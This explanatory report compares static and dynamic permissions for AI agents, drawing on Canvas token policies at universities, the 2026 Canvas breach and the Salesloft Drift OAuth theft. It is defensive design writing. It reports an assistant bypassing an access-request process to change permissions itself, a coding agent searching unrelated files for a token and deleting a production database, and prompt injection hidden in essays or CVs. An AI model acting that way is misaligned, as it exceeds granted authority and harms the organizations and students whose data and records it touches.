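# Dynamic, Scoped Permissions for AI Agents versus Static Access Grants, with Cases from Universities

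## How programs get access, and why agents make it harder

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files or changing records, and carries them out through tools. At a university, much of the useful work for an agent involves systems that hold other people's information. The learning management system (LMS) holds courses, submissions, messages and grades. The student information system (SIS) is the official database of enrolment, transcripts, holds and personal details. An agent needs permission to use either one, and that permission can be static or dynamic. Somebody sets a static grant in advance, and it stays in force whether or not the current task needs it. With a dynamic permission, the system decides what to allow when a task or action arises, and withdraws the permission when the task or action ends.

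Security engineers judge both forms by the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. It is one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason for it was to limit the damage a program can do. They also noted that when few programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to audit if someone misuses it.

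### Who is asking, and what they may do

Saltzer and Schroeder define authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access to particular information. A campus sign-in page only authenticates. A professor and a first-year student sign in through the same page, and then Canvas, a widely used LMS, shows the professor the whole gradebook and the student a single row. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on agents and permissions in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, and they stress how little authentication establishes about what an agent is allowed to do. A service can identify which agent sent a request without determining whether the agent may take that action for that person.

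Most people on a campus get their permissions through a role, which is a set of permissions attached to a position. Canvas has a role for teaching assistants (TAs), which universities adjust. Cal Poly Humboldt's *Canvas Roles and Permissions* lists one TA role that can edit grades and another that cannot. Brown University doesn't give undergraduate TAs access to grades by default, but they can request grading access on a form.

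Programs that don't serve one particular person usually run under a service account, which belongs to the program. According to Miami University's *What do the different Canvas user roles mean?*, students are added to Canvas courses automatically through Banner, the university's student information system, as they register. Service accounts typically handle feeds like this, because the same program moves the same fields between the same two systems every time.

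A program presents an access token instead of a password. The token is a string that proves what the program may do. A TA who wants a script to download the week's essays might generate a token in Canvas, if the university allows it, and paste it into the script. If the token is of the simplest kind, anyone who copies it from the TA's laptop can do whatever the script could do, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the receiving system cannot distinguish their requests from the script's.

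A scope defines which resources a permission covers, which operations it allows, and for whom. An app for booking office hours might have a scope that lets it read a lecturer's calendar but not change it. Such scopes are part of OAuth, a common standard that lets a user authorize one program to act in another without handing over a password. They are coarse, so a scope such as "email.send" covers both a note to one student and a note to the entire faculty.

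A token can also have an expiry time, after which it stops working. If a TA's appointment ends in December and her token has no expiry time, a forgotten script that uses it may still open the gradebook in March, unless somebody has revoked the token or removed her from the course.

### One agent under three permissions

Suppose a TA wants an agent to read one course's submissions for one term, draft feedback for her to revise, and do nothing else. What the agent can access depends on how she connects it.

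| The agent runs under | It can read | It can change | The access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| the TA's full account | every course she teaches or takes | anything she can change in any of them | when the account closes or somebody revokes the token |
| the default TA role in one course | submissions, grades, login IDs, email addresses | grades, assignments, files, enrolment | when she loses the role |
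| a permission cut to the task | submissions in that course | its own drafts | at the end of term, or after each assignment |

TAs are often students themselves, so an agent with full access to a TA's account could post under her name in the discussion forum of her own graduate seminar. The agent may also have access to her past courses. Instructure, the company that makes Canvas, says in its guide *What is the Teacher Assistant role?* that TAs at some institutions may have access to all past, current and future courses.

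Confining the agent to the TA role in the one course still gives it more access than it needs, because a role has to cover a person's whole job and drafting feedback is a small part of it. In Instructure's list of default permissions, last updated in December 2022, the TA role has more than forty. A TA can edit grades, delete assignments, message the whole class, add and remove students, and connect outside tools to the course. The role does not include access to SIS data or permission to submit work on a student's behalf. Some universities restrict the defaults further. Brown University does not let TAs add or remove students, and Humboldt has a TA role without grade editing, which would remove what is probably the most dangerous permission for this agent.

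The task requires the agent to read the submissions and save drafts that only the TA can see. A permission the task does not require is an over-grant. An under-grant leaves out something the agent needs to do the work properly, such as the marking rubric.

A narrow permission can still be static. If the TA grants it from September to December, the agent has it even on nights when there is nothing to read. A dynamic permission would give the agent access to the submissions when a deadline passes and remove it once the drafts are done.

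### Why agents strain static grants

A static grant suits a program whose behaviour someone can examine beforehand. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An Android app generally has a fixed purpose. Its developer picks permissions from a set list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has only a task stated in plain language, and that task may change a minute later.

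In one example, a user asks an agent in a web browser to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a platform where programmers track their work. The agent should have permission to open that issue and write in its comment box, but to do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have specified that permission before the user gave the task. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permission should change. Wiping the agent's working context first is safe, but the agent loses what it had learned. Keeping the context means working out the new permission when text from strangers is already in it.

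An agent that picks its own steps can overstep its authority even when no attacker is involved. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of a corporate assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly.

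Attackers make matters worse through prompt injection, in which they plant text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes recruiters who have a model score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The TA's agent is badly exposed because everything it reads comes from people with an interest in their own grades. A student could hide an instruction in white text on a white page. If the agent can only save drafts, the likely harm is a flattering draft, which the TA might catch. Under the default TA role, the same instruction could lead the agent to change a grade or message the whole class.

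David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fix this vulnerability completely. Databases had a problem that looks similar, which programmers solved by separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore advises using conventional, non-AI controls to limit what the system can do, rather than relying on keeping bad text out. He also repeats a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. If this rule were applied strictly, the TA's agent could not open a second student's essay while the first was still in its context, which is a tighter limit than even the permission scoped to the task.

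A flat ban on following instructions found in documents would not work either. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent summarizing a GitLab issue may learn from the page that the issue depends on another, and may sensibly summarize both.

Security engineers call the underlying problem the "confused deputy," in which someone gets a program to use its authority for the wrong party. The name goes back to 1988, when Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code for the machine, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission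 to write there and allowed it, so the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

Every check in that chain worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence on its own directory, but it could not specify which one it was using. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, then found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file could not have directed the output there.

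The TA's agent is in the compiler's position because it acts with the TA's authority while processing text written by students. David C sees a limit to the comparison. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so designers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

Agents are also fast, which leaves people little time to notice a mistake. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports, based on the founder's account, that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment, searched through unrelated files and found a token. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it could control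 the company's entire cloud infrastructure. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. The token's excessive permissions are partly to blame, and they had nothing to do with AI. A careless employee with that token could have sent the same command, but probably would not have searched unrelated files to find it.

### Why institutions keep static grants anyway

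The design that Biometric Update published for the access-request assistant shows the work a dynamic permission involves. An employee asks for view access to a dashboard. The workflow identifies the exact dashboard, a policy check confirms that she may request it, and the agent shows her what it will submit. Once she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action. This authorization expires if unused, and she must confirm again to request a different dashboard. If the agent tries to grant the access itself, the application rejects the attempt, because the agent's connection can only check permissions and a separate service changes them.

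Static grants are simpler and more predictable than dynamic ones. The TA knows in September what her role will allow in November. Static grants are also easier to review, because an auditor can see who can change grades in a course by reading a list of names and roles. When permissions come and go, the auditor also has to find out who or what can issue them, and under which rules. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that a system with fixed permissions was fairly easy to design, and that much of the complexity came from letting running programs request changes. Taking a permission away is also difficult. Cutting people off in the middle of their work may ruin it, but letting them finish may expose the file the owner wanted to protect.

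Old software is another obstacle, because an SIS that supports only accounts and roles cannot enforce a limit such as "until the drafts are done". Surapani and colleagues find that the field still lacks a widely adopted vocabulary for passing a task's purpose to the receiving system in a form it can enforce. An agent must also be authenticated before it can receive its first permission, so they propose a separate starting identity that authenticates the running program without authorizing it to act on a user's behalf. They also warn that heavy procedures push people towards unregistered agents running on shared keys, which would leave a university worse off than a static grant it knows about.

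For a feed that copies enrolments from one system to another in the same way every night, a narrow static grant is hard to beat. The harder cases are the ones where the task varies, and there a comparison has to count what each kind of permission costs as well as what it protects:

- What can the agent reach? This includes what it could read or change by mistake, or on a stranger's instruction.
- For how long? Hours in which the agent holds access and has no use for it are pure risk.
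- How often does the system refuse legitimate work, as when the agent cannot open the marking rubric?
- How often does a person have to answer an approval prompt, a request to allow a particular action before the agent takes it? A TA who must approve the opening of every essay might as well open them herself.
- How much delay do the checks add, including time spent waiting for an absent approver?
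- Does the scheme fit the sign-in, roles and accounts that the university already runs, or does the IT staff have to build and maintain something new?
- Does the log record who did what? If an agent borrows a shared administrator account, the log names that account and leaves out the person who made the request. Delegation avoids this: the user passes part of his or her authority to the agent, and the log records both identities.

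## Canvas access tokens, 2025 to 2027

Unless a university blocks it, anyone with a Canvas account can generate an access token on the settings page and paste it into a program. Between September 2025 and August 2026, Instructure required users to state a purpose for each token and then added time limits, while several universities stopped issuing tokens to students. According to the University of Missouri System's *Canvas user API token policy*, Instructure will remove the tokens in the first half of 2027. Most of these changes shorten how long a token works rather than limit what it can access, although access matters more when an AI agent can do damage in seconds.

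### What a Canvas token can do

A program uses the token to read and change what is in Canvas through its application programming interface (API), a set of commands for software. Canvas carries out each command as if the token's owner had given it. The fullest case against this arrangement is the University of Missouri System's *UM Information Security justification for disabling Canvas API Tokens*. A student's token gives a program access to every course, grade, submission and message that the student can see. With a lecturer's token, the program may also change grades and send messages. The owner cannot limit the token to read-only access or to one course.

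The token also skips multi-factor authentication (MFA), in which a university asks for a second proof of identity at sign-in, such as a code on a phone. Anyone who copies the token can therefore use it from any machine. The security staff at the University of Missouri System compare it to "a permanent password that ignores MFA".

Their third complaint is that Canvas's logs make it hard to distinguish a token's activity from the owner's own and don't reliably identify the service that used the token. If a student's grade changes, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the lecturer, her script, or a company to which she gave the token changed it.

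AI products have made this more pressing because many of them, including browser extensions, now ask for a Canvas token to summarize coursework, draft feedback or submit assignments. Outside companies host these products, often without a contract with the university. The University of Missouri System also warns that a badly written agent can send so many requests that Canvas slows down or fails for everyone.

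### Developer keys and their scopes

Canvas also lets programs in through developer keys. An administrator registers a program with a key, and the program then gets an OAuth token for each user who approves it. *Instructure/Canvas Security Incident* (2026), guidance from MOREnet, Missouri's research and education network, distinguishes keys a university creates from keys Instructure manages. For its own keys, the university can see when a program last used each one and how many tokens belong to it, and can turn off a key nobody needs. If a program uses user-generated tokens instead, staff have to look for it user by user.

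A developer key can also limit a program with scopes. In Instructure's *Access Tokens API*, a scope combines a type of request, such as one that changes an existing record, with an address pattern containing blanks. The scope for updating a token has blanks for the user's number and the token's number. Scopes like this could let a program read submissions but not change grades. They could not confine it to one history course, because the course number would be another blank. To keep the program out of other courses, the university has to rely on the roles of the user whose account the program runs under.

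According to the same documentation, a request to create a user token may include a list of scopes, but Canvas ignores the list unless the "enable scopes" option is on for the default developer key. With the option off, the token inherits all of the user's permissions. Missouri's claim that nobody can narrow a user token therefore fits the ordinary case, though a university with the right settings and some technical effort should be able to issue a narrower one.

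### The rules of autumn 2025

On 10 September 2025, Instructure's *Canvas Deploy Notes (2025-09-10)* (2025) announced the first restriction, a checkbox that stops students from creating tokens. *Strengthening Security in Canvas* (Nast, 2025), a post on Instructure's community site, describes a second checkbox that limits token creation to administrators.

On 8 October 2025, Instructure began requiring every new token to have a stated purpose. Users with only student roles also had to choose an expiry date no more than 120 days away. Nast explains that 120 days is longer than most courses, so a token made for coursework should last until the course ends. Instructure's *Canvas Deploy Notes (2025-10-08)* (2025) confirms that teachers, TAs, course designers and administrators could still create tokens with no expiry date. Administrators could now also see and delete a user's tokens from that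 user's profile page.

In November, Instructure (2025) extended the student block to observers, an account type often used by parents. It gave academic integrity as the benefit of the 120-day limit. Nast had said more specifically that Instructure had seen more students set up AI integrations to complete their assignments.

A 120-day limit does little to prevent that kind of cheating, because a student who automates her homework in September can continue until the course ends. The block and the administrator's delete button are more effective, but neither affects an agent that works through a logged-in browser, because it doesn't need a token.

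The rule also exempted anyone with a second role in Canvas, so a graduate student who worked as a TA could still create a token that never expired. Nast suggested a workaround for universities that wanted a student to have a longer-lasting token, which was to give the student another role with all its permissions locked down. Tokens that the Canvas mobile app creates when a user logs in were exempt too. Instructure says in a guide for administrators that those tokens never expire unless somebody deletes them.

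The purpose requirement was useful mainly for housekeeping, because a purpose is a line of text for people to read and does not restrict the token. An administrator who posts as froye001 commented under Nast's article that the report listing all of a university's tokens left out the purpose and the creation date, and that for many tokens both the expiry date and the date of last use read "never". Staff therefore couldn't tell when a token was made or notice a sudden surge of new ones. They also had trouble matching a token in the report to the same token on the user's page.

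Other administrators explained why they didn't want every token to expire. One, who posts as chriscas, runs a nightly service that uploads data from the student information system to Canvas, the kind of job that suits a static grant. The service has its own account, a custom role and a token. Replacing the token every 120 days would require change management each time, and the upload would stop if someone forgot. A second administrator reported the same setup. Nast replied that Instructure had not forced expiry dates on everyone because of jobs like these.

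A commenter called dbrace disagreed, arguing that administrators' tokens most need expiry dates because they have the widest access. He has a point about the danger, but an expiry date is a crude remedy, because a thief can use all of a token's access until it expires. A custom role like the one chriscas described limits that access from the start.

Instructure also tried to improve the logs. Its *Introducing Stronger API Governance in Canvas* told developers that each request would need a User-Agent header, which names the program sending it. The test version of Canvas began rejecting requests without one on 1 October. In the comments on *Enforcing User-Agent Header for Canvas API Requests*, a developer reported that this had cut off all of his team's development systems. Instructure had planned to enforce the rule in the live system on 17 January 2026, but moved the date to 20 June because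 many partners' programs still didn't comply. The header should help staff identify legitimate programs, though someone using a stolen token can write any name in it.

### How the May 2026 intruders got in

On 1 May 2026 Instructure disclosed that someone had broken into Canvas. The intruders returned on 7 May, during exam season, and put a ransom message on pages that students and teachers saw. Higher Ed Dive's *2nd Canvas data breach causes major disruptions for colleges* reports that Pennsylvania State University cancelled the tests scheduled for that Thursday night and all of Friday.

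Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) lists usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages among the data involved. The University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026) reports that data Instructure gave the university in September 2026 confirmed that the messages covered 2019 to May 2026.

The way in was a support ticket. Instructure traced the break-in to a flaw in how Canvas handled tickets from Free for Teacher, a version of Canvas that individual teachers could use without paying. The U.S. Department of Education's *Ongoing Cybersecurity Incident Involving Canvas Learning Management System* (2026) also names these accounts as the entry point. Instructure gave more detail in a webinar for customers, which Hill, in *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response*, reports step by step:

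- On 22 April the attacker submitted a ticket with a linked file that contained hidden code.
- On 25 April a customer service representative opened the ticket, and the code ran inside the representative's signed-in session.
- From 28 to 30 April the attacker used the representative's privileges to take data through Canvas's APIs. Instructure noticed on 29 April and had cut off the access by 30 April.
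- On 7 May the attacker used a second flaw, in the discussion feature, to change the pages of about 300 accounts.

In this technique, called stored cross-site scripting, a website saves an attacker's code and later runs it in somebody else's browser. Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the second attack lasted about ten minutes before it was shut down, and that the attacker took no more data.

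Instructure's public account does not describe the attackers using user-generated tokens, such as one stolen from a student's script or a lecturer's laptop, and the company said early on that it had found no compromise of credentials. Neither a 120-day limit on student tokens nor a complete ban on them would have stopped code from running in an employee's browser.

Hill's list of Instructure's repairs also covers OAuth tokens, a different kind of token. They can no longer be generated through JavaScript, the language of code that runs inside web pages. Instructure (2026) describes a related change on 8 May. Some universities had used JavaScript to accept a program's permission request on the user's behalf, and users now have to approve these requests themselves. These repairs suggest that the hidden code may have obtained a token from within the representative's session, but Instructure has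 not said that it did. Internet2's *Ongoing Instructure Security Incident and NET+ Support* offers a fuller forensic summary to subscribing institutions but not to the public.

The support representative's permissions deserve more attention than the students' tokens. In *The Instructure Canvas Breach 2026*, Helme (2026) infers from the scale of the theft that the representative's session must have had access to every Canvas customer's data. Instructure has not described how far such sessions reach, so he labels this an inference. If he is right, support staff held a very broad static grant while opening files from strangers all day. An AI agent that reads student essays under a TA's full account is in much the same position.

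Instructure's changes to its own staff's access come closer to dynamic permission than any change it made to user tokens. Employees must now sign in through a designated provider before they manage a customer's developer keys or change certain security settings; an open session is no longer enough. The company also hid the secret part of each developer key after its creation, and later announced on *The Product Blog* mandatory MFA for administrators.

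### Ninety days, and then removal

Ohio State University turned off token creation in May, while its Canvas site was offline after the attack. The attack affected the timing, but staff had already planned the change for the end of the spring semester, according to the *CarmenCanvas* notice, named after the university's version of Canvas.

By August, Instructure had expired all existing personal tokens at Ohio State University, according to the university's second *CarmenCanvas* notice. From 13 August, instructors could create new tokens that last up to 90 days, a limit that Instructure sets and the university cannot adjust. Students still could not create any.

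University of Florida's *API Tokens* gives the same 90-day maximum and rules out extensions. BYU-Idaho's *Canvas API Token Request Process* says that all existing tokens at the university disappeared on 31 July 2026, but does not make clear whether Instructure or the university removed them.

Instructure's log of precautionary changes after the attack lists changes to passwords, MFA and developer keys in May, but none to user tokens. The evidence for the summer changes therefore comes from the universities. Two of them report the same 90-day limit, so it is unlikely to be one campus's mistake. Only Ohio State says explicitly that Instructure expired the old tokens.

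The evidence for the planned removal is weaker. The University of Missouri System tells its users that tokens will stop being available in the first half of 2027, and that it doesn't know whether Instructure will offer an acceptable replacement. As of May 2026, Instructure's *Upcoming Canvas Changes* (2026) did not mention the removal, but its entries ran only to July, so the omission is weak evidence against a 2027 removal. Nast had written in 2025 that Instructure hoped to move people off user-generated tokens entirely, partly by making developer keys usable for more purposes. Missouri's date is plausible, but Instructure has published nothing that confirms it.

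Missouri's security staff have said they would change their minds if tokens could be scoped and audited, were short-lived, and were backed by MFA or an equivalent. Developer keys partly meet these conditions. They work less well when nobody is present to approve anything, as with the upload service that chriscas described. He thought a developer key could work for it, but the resulting token would have to belong to the service account. If it belonged to an employee, the upload could fail when that employee changed jobs.

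### What universities allow, and what people lost

Universities have responded differently to the same product. The University of Missouri System refuses all student requests and grants tokens to instructors and staff only in rare cases, after vetting. It points everyone else to reviewed outside tools and a short list of licensed AI products, including ChatGPT's education version and Copilot. The University System of New Hampshire gives many of the same reasons in its *Canvas* policy, in nearly the same words, including the warning about overload, and names its own approved AI tools, DeepThought and Copilot.

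Texas A&M University's *Canvas API Access Token Request Policy* (2025) limits tokens to course staff who use them for teaching. Applicants describe the purpose, the scopes and the data the program will read or write, promise not to connect outside vendors, and choose a period of up to six months. Administrators review every token between the long semesters. The questions on the form are good, but writing "read submissions only" in answer to them doesn't by itself change what the token can do.

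UW-Madison is less restrictive with students, who have had to apply for tokens since 14 November 2025. Once a request is approved, an administrator creates the token and sends a link to a secure note, according to UW-Madison's *Canvas* (2025) help page. The link works for seven days, and the student activates the token in Canvas. Case Western Reserve University's *Canvas API Access Token Procedure* requires a faculty sponsor for a student's token and limits it to 30 days.

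Only BYU-Idaho describes a restriction on what a student's token can do. Students there get read-only tokens, so a calendar or to-do app can still fetch their deadlines, but no program can submit an assignment or post a comment for them. The university wants to keep AI tools from changing things in Canvas while still giving students access to their own information. Read-only tokens address cheating more directly than a 120-day expiry does, although a student could still have a program read the assignment and write an answer, then paste it in herself.

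| University | Can students get a token? | Longest life stated | Can the token do less than its owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Missouri System | no | none given | no, according to its security staff |
| Ohio State University | no | 90 days | not stated |
| University of Florida | no | 90 days | no |
| BYU-Idaho | yes, on request | none given | yes, students' tokens are read-only |
| UW-Madison | yes, on request | 120 days | no |
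| Texas A&M University | no | six months, renewable | applicants state the scope they need |
| Case Western Reserve University | yes, with a sponsor | 30 days | students' use must normally relate to coursework |

The UW-Madison and Texas A&M limits date from 2025. If Instructure's 90-day maximum applies to every university, as Ohio State's notice implies, tokens can no longer last 120 days or six months.

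Students lost the most. Nast thought most students with a legitimate use for the API needed it for coursework, but students at Ohio State and Florida can no longer get a token even for that. A student who had built a private to-do list from her Canvas deadlines would also lose it at Missouri, but could keep it at BYU-Idaho.

Instructors mainly lost continuous access. At Ohio State, they could not create tokens from early May to mid-August, and their old ones stopped working during that period. At the University of Florida, a lecturer whose script uses a token must request a new one before the token's 90 days run out, or the script may stop working. Texas A&M does not help instructors write their programs.

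The support staff's complaints are the best documented because they posted them under Nast's article. In October 2025, chriscas could create a token for another user only by acting as that user inside Canvas, which took extra steps and a powerful permission that existed only at the top level of the university's account. Instructure's *Users* documentation now describes a separate permission for creating tokens for another person. Staff with that permission no longer have to act as the user, but they still have to read the requests, issue the tokens and answer questions when tokens expire. None of the commenters estimated how many hours this work takes.

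### The feedback agent with a 90-day token

Suppose the TA who wants an agent to draft feedback works under Florida's rules. The instructor approves her request, and she gets a token that works from 1 September to 30 November. It may expire before the last essays come in, and she has to apply again to finish the term.

Until then, the agent can reach everything her account can, at any hour. If there are twelve deadlines in those 90 days and the agent works for an hour after each, it needs access for 12 of the 2,160 hours, or about half a percent of the time.

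A token's expiry date stops a forgotten script from opening the gradebook after that date, but it doesn't protect grades while the token is still valid. An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a student's essay can change a grade on the token's first day.

A read-only token would be safer because the agent couldn't change a grade or message the class. The TA could keep the agent's drafts outside Canvas. The agent could still read her private messages and her other courses, and might leak them if it could send text elsewhere. BYU-Idaho might not give her a read-only token, because it treats student employees as employees and grants them write access when their administrative role requires it.

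Developer key scopes could further restrict the agent to reading submissions, but it could still do so in every course where the TA may read them. To confine it to one course, the university could copy what chriscas did for his upload service. An administrator would create a service account for the agent, enrol it in that course alone, and give it a custom role that can see submissions and little else. A scoped token on that account would come close to the permission the task needs. However, the university would have to set up and later remove an account for each such agent, and the log would record the agent's actions under the service account, with no mention of the TA.

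Even that token would remain valid between deadlines. To prevent that with Canvas's current tools, someone would have to delete the token after each batch of essays and issue another before the next. Under UW-Madison's procedure, every assignment would then require a request form, an administrator and a new secure link.

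## The Salesloft Drift theft and short-lived delegated tokens

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to copy business data from a varied group of companies that all used Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites. Drift belonged to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. It held tokens because it connected to its customers' other systems, above all Salesforce, where companies keep records of customers, sales and support requests. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that the theft might have affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

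Not all of the 700 lost data. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes the identity company Okta in that number, although the thieves failed to break in. When the article appeared, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that the attacks had reached them.

### What the thieves could do with the tokens

Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes how the thieves got into the company's GitHub account, where its programmers keep code, between March and June 2025, months before the theft. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that customers had granted. By Salesloft's account, they did not need to trick the chat agent with a planted instruction, because they could use its tokens directly.

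*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the incident, dates the Salesforce thefts to between 8 and 18 August. The thieves queried records of support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities, and exported large volumes of data. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. The investigators think the thieves were mainly after these credentials.

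They also used Drift's email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that somebody had specifically connected to Drift, so the thieves could not use them to read everyone else's mail at the same company.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, published a timeline of what happened in its own Salesforce system:

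- On 12 August at 22:14 UTC, the thieves logged in with Drift's credential and listed the kinds of record they could find.
- On 13 and 14 August, they studied how the support cases were organized, counted accounts and users, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept.
- On 16 August, they counted the support cases.
- On 17 August at 11:11, they started a bulk export and had the text of the cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide it.
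- On 20 August, Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers.
- On 23 August, Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare that the theft had affected it.

The stolen text contained 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own services, because customers sometimes paste them into support requests. Cloudflare replaced all of them and found no suspicious use.

Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. That job doesn't seem to require permission to export every support case, so Drift probably had more access than it needed. But neither Cloudflare's timeline nor Google's report lists the scopes Drift held.

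The tokens' intended lifetime is unclear too. OAuth programs often hold two tokens. The access token gives access to the data and may expire within minutes or hours. The refresh token lasts longer, and the program exchanges it for a new access token without another sign-in by the user. In an older edition of Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*, the default setting keeps a refresh token valid until somebody revokes it, so if Drift's customers kept that default, their grants were fully static.

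Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. It kept the token active and planned to retire it by the end of August, after confirming that nothing still used it. Salesforce's warning came a week after the thefts ended. Zscaler revoked the token at once, but its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that revoking it "didn't really matter by that point".

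### Why the same theft failed at Okta

The thieves also had a working token for Okta's Salesforce system. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that their attempt to use it failed because it came from an unauthorized IP address, the number that identifies where on the internet a connection comes from. Drift's servers connected from a known list of addresses, and Okta had configured Salesforce to accept the token only from permitted addresses.

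Okta sells identity products, and this account makes it look good. Still, Curry drew much the same lesson after losing data, saying that Zscaler should have limited the addresses and replaced its tokens more often. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the same controls protected the company again when thieves stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, that autumn.

Setting up address restrictions takes what Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, described to CyberScoop as "days and weeks of continuous testing". Many software companies don't offer the setting, according to Okta. Salesforce did, and its default policy was to enforce address restrictions, but this had no effect for customers who hadn't configured any.

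An address check also depends on where the thief's requests come from. These thieves had been inside Drift's cloud environment, and Okta's restriction might have let them through if they had sent their requests from Drift's own servers. For the TA's feedback agent, the check would work well if the agent ran on a university server but badly if it ran on a laptop that moves between home, campus and a café.

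Okta therefore also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a method that binds the token to one program. The program signs each request with a secret key, and the receiving system rejects the token without a matching signature. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, but if the program stores its key in the same place, the thief may copy both.

### How much a one-hour token helps

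Some universities now limit Canvas tokens to 90 days, which is 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token lasts.

The gap matters most when nobody notices the theft. With one-hour tokens, the feedback agent would hold a live token only during the 12 hours it works, out of the 2,160 hours in 90 days. Someone who copied its files at a random moment in that period would have a 1 in 180 chance of finding a live token. With a 90-day token, the chance would be 100 percent.

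A refresh token can undo most of that gain. If the agent stores one that lasts 90 days and a thief copies it on the first day, the thief can exchange it for a new access token every hour, up to 2,160 times, until somebody revokes it. In the Drift case, the thieves had enough time even though Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens 12 days (288 hours) after the first known thefts.

Cloudflare's log records activity by the thieves at seven times, each more than an hour from the next. With one-hour tokens and no refresh token, they would have needed at least seven tokens. But the export took less than four minutes, so one token stolen at the right moment would have been enough to complete it.

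Since the theft, Salesforce has made refresh tokens harder to abuse. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* gave its partners until 11 May 2026 to add four protections to any app in use at more than two customers. One of them, Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), protects the sign-in step from interception. The others apply to refresh tokens:

- Rotation makes each refresh token work only once. If the real program uses it first, the thief's copy stops working. If the thief is first, the real program's next attempt fails, and its developers should treat that failure as a possible alarm.
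- An idle limit cancels a refresh token that no one has used for 30 days. Each use restarts the 30 days, so a thief can keep the token alive.
- An address list rejects refresh requests from anywhere else. It does not cover access tokens, so one that a thief has already copied may work from any address until it expires, unless the customer has restricted those too.

Rotation would have been less reliable for Zscaler. If Drift had stopped refreshing the unused token, only the thieves would have been using it, so rotation would not have triggered an alert.

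Ordinary users had to spend some time on these changes. The data company Qlik could not move its customers' existing Salesforce connections to the new rules automatically, so each customer had to change a setting and sign in again on or after 5 May. Docusign (2026) was still rolling out the four protections in early August, three months after the due date.

### A token for one course and one operation

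A university could build a much narrower permission from published parts of OAuth. Suppose the TA's agent may only read essays in HIST 210. Canvas cannot limit a token's scope to one course, so the university would run a small service in front of it, called a submissions gateway. The gateway would fetch essays from Canvas and give them only to programs with the right token.

The standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs. In order, the steps would be:

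1. The TA signs in at the university's identity service with her password and a second factor. The agent sees neither. Its program receives a token showing that she has signed in.
2. The program asks for access to one course and one operation. Instead of a coarse scope such as "submissions.read", Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396, published in 2023) let the program send a structured description, with separate fields for the kind of permission, the action and the particular item. The identity service checks that she is a TA in the course and shows her the request.
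3. Once she approves, the program uses token exchange (RFC 8693, published in 2020). It sends the identity service two tokens, one for the TA and one for the agent, and gets back a new one that names both.
4. The program also names the system that will receive the new token, here the gateway. A further standard, RFC 8707, defines how to do this.
5. The agent sends the token to the gateway with each request. The gateway checks who issued it, whether it is the named recipient, whether the token has expired, and whether the essay belongs to HIST 210.
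6. After an hour the token expires. If the agent finishes early, its program can ask the identity service to revoke the token.

The content of the token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "university-sign-in",
  "sub": "ta-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "feedback-agent-12" },
  "aud": "submissions-gateway",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "course_submissions",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "hist-210-autumn-2026"
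  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "p7Kx-shortened" },
  "iat": 1791331200,
  "exp": 1791334800,
  "jti": "f3c9-0071"
}
```

The identity service signs the token, so the gateway can detect any change to it.

| Field | Meaning | Use in this case |
|---|---|---|
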